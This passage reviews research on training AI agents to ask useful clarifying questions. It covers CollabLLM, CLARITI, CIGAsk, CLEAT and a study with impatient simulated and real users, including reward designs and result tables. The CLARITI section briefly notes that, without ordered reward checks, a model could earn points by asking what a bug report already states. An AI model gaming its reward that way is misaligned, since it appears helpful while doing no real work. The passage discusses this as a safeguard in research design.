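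Some evidence suggests that this process discourages doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how a reward model scored plain statements, statements expressing certainty and statements expressing doubt. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Human raters also marked down doubtful replies, and chose plain replies slightly more often than certain ones. So raters seem to dislike doubt, which is slightly different from the common claim that they like confidence. The study covered hedged answers, and raters may treat clarifying questions differently. It is also an early result, from models that developers have since replaced.

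Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) tried to correct the problem by judging a clarifying question on what followed the user's answer, which a rater who judges only the next reply can't do. According to M R and colleagues, Zhang's team simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question, then preferred the clarifying question whose answers best helped the model work out what each user meant.

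After training, a developer's instructions can still push an agent toward asking or toward guessing. OpenAI advises letting an agent take reversible steps without permission, and it also advises having the agent ask about preferences early. The two are compatible because permission to take a harmless step is different from information about what the user wants. Telling an agent only to keep working until the job is done would be riskier, since the agent could take that as a reason to guess which database the manager meant. Scale AI found with its note about a busy executive that such wording matters in practice.

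### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Several teams have tried to train models to ask better questions. Most have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This takes thousands of conversations, so a simulated user usually answers the questions.

CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for how the conversation goes afterwards. According to M R and colleagues, the researchers simulate the turns that might follow and score them for task performance, efficiency and engagement. A useful question can therefore earn a reward by leading to a better result, while a needless one should lose some reward for inefficiency. Wu and colleagues also tried the method with real users on writing tasks.

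Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computing, especially when the task is to repair a program. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated in advance which questions would help, and rewarded a model for asking those. Their model, CLARITI, only writes the questions, and a separate coding agent receives the replies and repairs the program.

The researchers began by removing information from real bug reports. A coding agent solved 43.8% of 700 sampled tasks with the full report and 23.7% with information missing. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Information about the error, such as the message the program displayed, seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to fix the bug. The margins of error overlapped, so this order is uncertain.

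The paper argues that what people most often leave out, what the program should have done, is less important information. Its text says that this was missing from 65% of badly specified reports and error information from 33%, but its table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful and the most often missing, and a model that simply asks for what people usually forget would do better than the paper suggests.

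The training reward has four equally weighted parts. A set of questions loses reward if the report already answers them, if they are generic or repetitive, or if the user couldn't answer them. It gains reward for asking about the kinds of information that seemed to matter most. A set that fails one part gets no credit for the parts after it. Otherwise, a model could earn points by asking what the report already says, because the user can always answer that.

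The team first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 3,000 examples of good questions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 1,000 more bug reports. In the final test, on 250 incomplete reports, GPT-5 played the user and answered the model's questions using the full version of each report.

| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
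| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. It also solved three more of the 250 tasks, which could easily be chance. Missing information lowered success by 19.2 percentage points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or 4.8 points per question, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. The comparison shows that training can make questions more efficient, but not that CLARITI would match a current model, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading one.

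The user could answer only about 37% of the questions from either model. Someone who knows only what the full report contains could therefore answer about one of every three questions from CLARITI. Real users may know more than that, or less. In one case, GPT-5 asked a user to distinguish explicit spaces from flexible spacing inside a typesetting program, while CLARITI asked for a screenshot. In another, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

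When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the agent's input. That may explain part of the drop, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain all of it. Removing the reward for important information lowered success to 32.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

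### Rewarding a useful reply

Training can also reward a question based on whether the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, as in CIGAsk, a method Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* In one of their examples, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax figure, from a table with columns for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

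To score a question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. If the probability stays at 20%, the reward is zero. Without a fixed copy, the model would score its own questions by a standard that changed as it learned. When the researchers let the current model do the scoring, its answers got much worse and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

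This score can improve only the questions a model already asks, so Li and colleagues added a reward for deciding correctly whether to ask:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

These numbers imply a threshold for asking. If the model assigns probability b to a request being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) on average, and not asking earns −0.3b. Asking is better when b is above one third, even without counting any benefit from the reply. Doubling the penalty for a needless question to 0.6 would raise the threshold to one half. The numbers therefore determine how much the model bothers its users, but Li and colleagues didn't derive them from the value of anyone's time.

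The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 on three sets of questions and answers, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew what each request meant. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version's results on PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial reports. Answer quality measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Version | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
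|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained only to imitate example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Also rewarded for useful replies | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Also rewarded for asking at the right time | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| Both added rewards | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Rewarding correct answers was not enough to teach the model to ask, even with a user willing to reply. The model rarely asked questions at the start of reinforcement learning, so training gave it few examples of a question helping. Although adding a user to a test makes asking the better policy, a model may need a more direct reward to learn to ask.

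With the full method, the model still asks many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be needless. Early-warning scores in hospitals similarly produce many false alarms. The model asked for clarification much less often on general-knowledge questions from outside its training, in 6–9% of cases.

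The method also requires people to first label each request as ambiguous or clear. A developer could do this for questions about tables, but it would be harder for "clean up the old staging database", because that request looks clear until someone discovers there are two such databases.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

A question is useful only if the reply can change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a question according to how much asking it improves the outcome of the task.

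At a chosen point in a task, the training program makes several copies of the conversation. In some, the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as usual. The question's value is the average score of the copies that ask minus the average score of the copies that carry on. If two copies that carry on score 0 and 1, and two that ask both score 1, the question is worth 0.5. If the agent later learns to find the missing fact in the records, the copies that carry on will also score 1 and the question will be worth nothing, so the researchers keep measuring its value as the agent improves.

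They use these comparisons to train both the agent and a small controller, which predicts the value of each possible question and has the agent ask when that value is above zero. The calculation includes no penalty for asking unless the test penalizes questions. Some tests do so indirectly by limiting the number of turns, so that every question leaves the agent fewer turns for the job. On two customer-service tests with such a limit, favoring questions that revealed the most about the user made the agent perform slightly worse than giving it no guidance.

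The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model than CLARITI's. On IN3, a test with both vague and clear instructions, the trained agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. It chose correctly between asking and proceeding on 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 65.7% before training and 77.5% after training on example conversations alone. Because its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones.

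Asking at the right time didn't always get the agent what it needed. On IN3, it recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, a harder test whose questions leave out information, it obtained every necessary detail in only 35% of tasks, up from 24% before training. It answered 48% correctly, so it must have guessed or inferred missing details in some of the tasks it got right.

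The same team trained Qwen3-4B with its own adaptation of CollabLLM, and the model scored 67.9% on the IN3 choice between asking and proceeding, barely above the untrained model. This is weak evidence against CollabLLM, because the adaptation used a fixed set of example conversations and the researchers were testing a rival method.

Part of CLEAT's benefit seems to remain in the agent without the controller. On a travel-planning test, the agent's score rose from 27% to 64% with the controller and was still 59% without it. But the controller can choose only from a list of up to six missing facts, which another model writes, and it puts each one into a standard question. If the list omits the finance report that uses staging_2024, the controller can't prompt the agent to ask about it.

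### Users who stop answering

Most of these methods put no direct price on the user's time:

| Method | What earns the reward | What discourages extra questions in training | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | A better conversation and result | A measure of efficiency | Yes |
| CLARITI | New, specific, answerable and important questions | Lower reward for poor questions | No |
| CIGAsk | Correct answers, useful replies and asking at the right time | A penalty when the request was clear | No |
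| CLEAT | A better result than carrying on | Only the limits or prices in the test | No |
| M R and colleagues | Recovering details the user left out | A limited number of replies | Yes |

M R and colleagues limited the number of replies because real users lose patience. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid one to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant asked questions and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description recovered.

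Their reward counted every detail equally, although they argue that some details matter more than others. When they weighted the details by estimated importance, the scores hardly changed, so equal weighting probably made little difference for pictures. It could matter a great deal for a database, where one detail might be the color of a chart and another whether to delete the data.

They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B. One practiced on a patient user who answered every question it was allowed to ask. The other practiced on an impatient user who might stop at any point and was more likely to stop as the conversation went on. The table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered when it could ask one question per detail.

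| Assistant | No questions | Patient simulated user | Impatient simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | – |
| Trained with patient users | 14% | 78% | 69% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18% | 76% | 66% |

Training improved the assistant's questions but hardly improved its guesses. Practicing with impatient users also didn't prepare it to deal with them. That practice could have taught it to ask the most valuable question first, in case the user stopped answering, but perhaps it had little incentive to learn this because every detail earned the same reward.

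The trained assistants also stopped too early when they chose how many questions to ask. They recovered 7–13 percentage points less than when the researchers fixed the number at one per hidden detail. Knowing what to ask and knowing when to stop seem to be separate skills, and this reward mainly taught the assistants what to ask.

### What happened with real people

M R and colleagues then recruited 76 people online to test the version trained with patient users. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, described it and answered up to 15 questions before the assistant produced its picture. Three rounds used the trained assistant and three the untrained one. Participants could stop answering at any time, and the researchers offered a $2 bonus for good results to discourage them from skipping questions.

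| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Total time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Gain in similarity between picture and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant produced a better picture in less time and with fewer questions. The gain in similarity nearly doubled but was small in both cases, and the researchers didn't test whether people could see the difference. On the same kind of measure, training had given an advantage of 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users, depending on which texts and images the researchers compared, but only 0.014 to 0.034 with people. This may be partly because participants wrote fairly full descriptions, typically 74 words, which left less for questions to add.

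The simulated users' patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked, but people stopped sooner when the questions were better, answering about two fewer per round. M R and colleagues think participants stopped once they felt they had said enough. The better questions may also have tired participants, since each was about 21 words longer on average and drew a longer answer. Participants spent less time in total, which makes fatigue less likely, but the study didn't measure effort or satisfaction.

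Questions about this task were easier to answer than questions about most real tasks, because participants had the photograph in front of them. They could always check a detail and never had to decide what they wanted. A manager who is asked whether to keep the old data may not have decided yet, and can't look up the answer.

### Replies that are wrong or incomplete

None of these methods trains an agent to deal with a user who is sometimes wrong. The user in CLARITI quotes the full bug report, the user in CIGAsk knows what every request means, and the user in M R and colleagues' method may stop replying but doesn't mislead the agent. But in the planning experiment by Tang and colleagues, real people often left out the crucial fact.

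An agent trained on perfect replies will probably overestimate how much asking helps. Suppose it completes a task 50% of the time by guessing, 90% after a correct reply and 10% after a wrong one. In training, where every reply is correct, asking adds 40 percentage points. If a quarter of a real user's replies are wrong, the agent succeeds 70% of the time after asking, so asking adds only 20 points. If half are wrong, asking adds nothing. Training on perfect replies also gives the agent no reason to learn to check a reply against the records, even when checking takes a few seconds.

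Real users can't easily replace simulated ones in training either. CLEAT compares several continuations of a conversation from the same point, and a person can't forget one continuation before starting the next. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the lack of tests with real users. They also used the same model to simulate the user and, where a test needed a judge, to grade the results, so errors in the model could affect both. CLARITI's results are less vulnerable to this because ordinary software tests determined whether the repair worked.

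A developer could make the simulated users less helpful. M R and colleagues suggest making the simulated users' patience depend on how much important information is still missing, which would fit how participants behaved. The simulated users could also sometimes answer wrongly or say they don't know, as the manager might if the agent asked him whether anyone still uses staging_2024.
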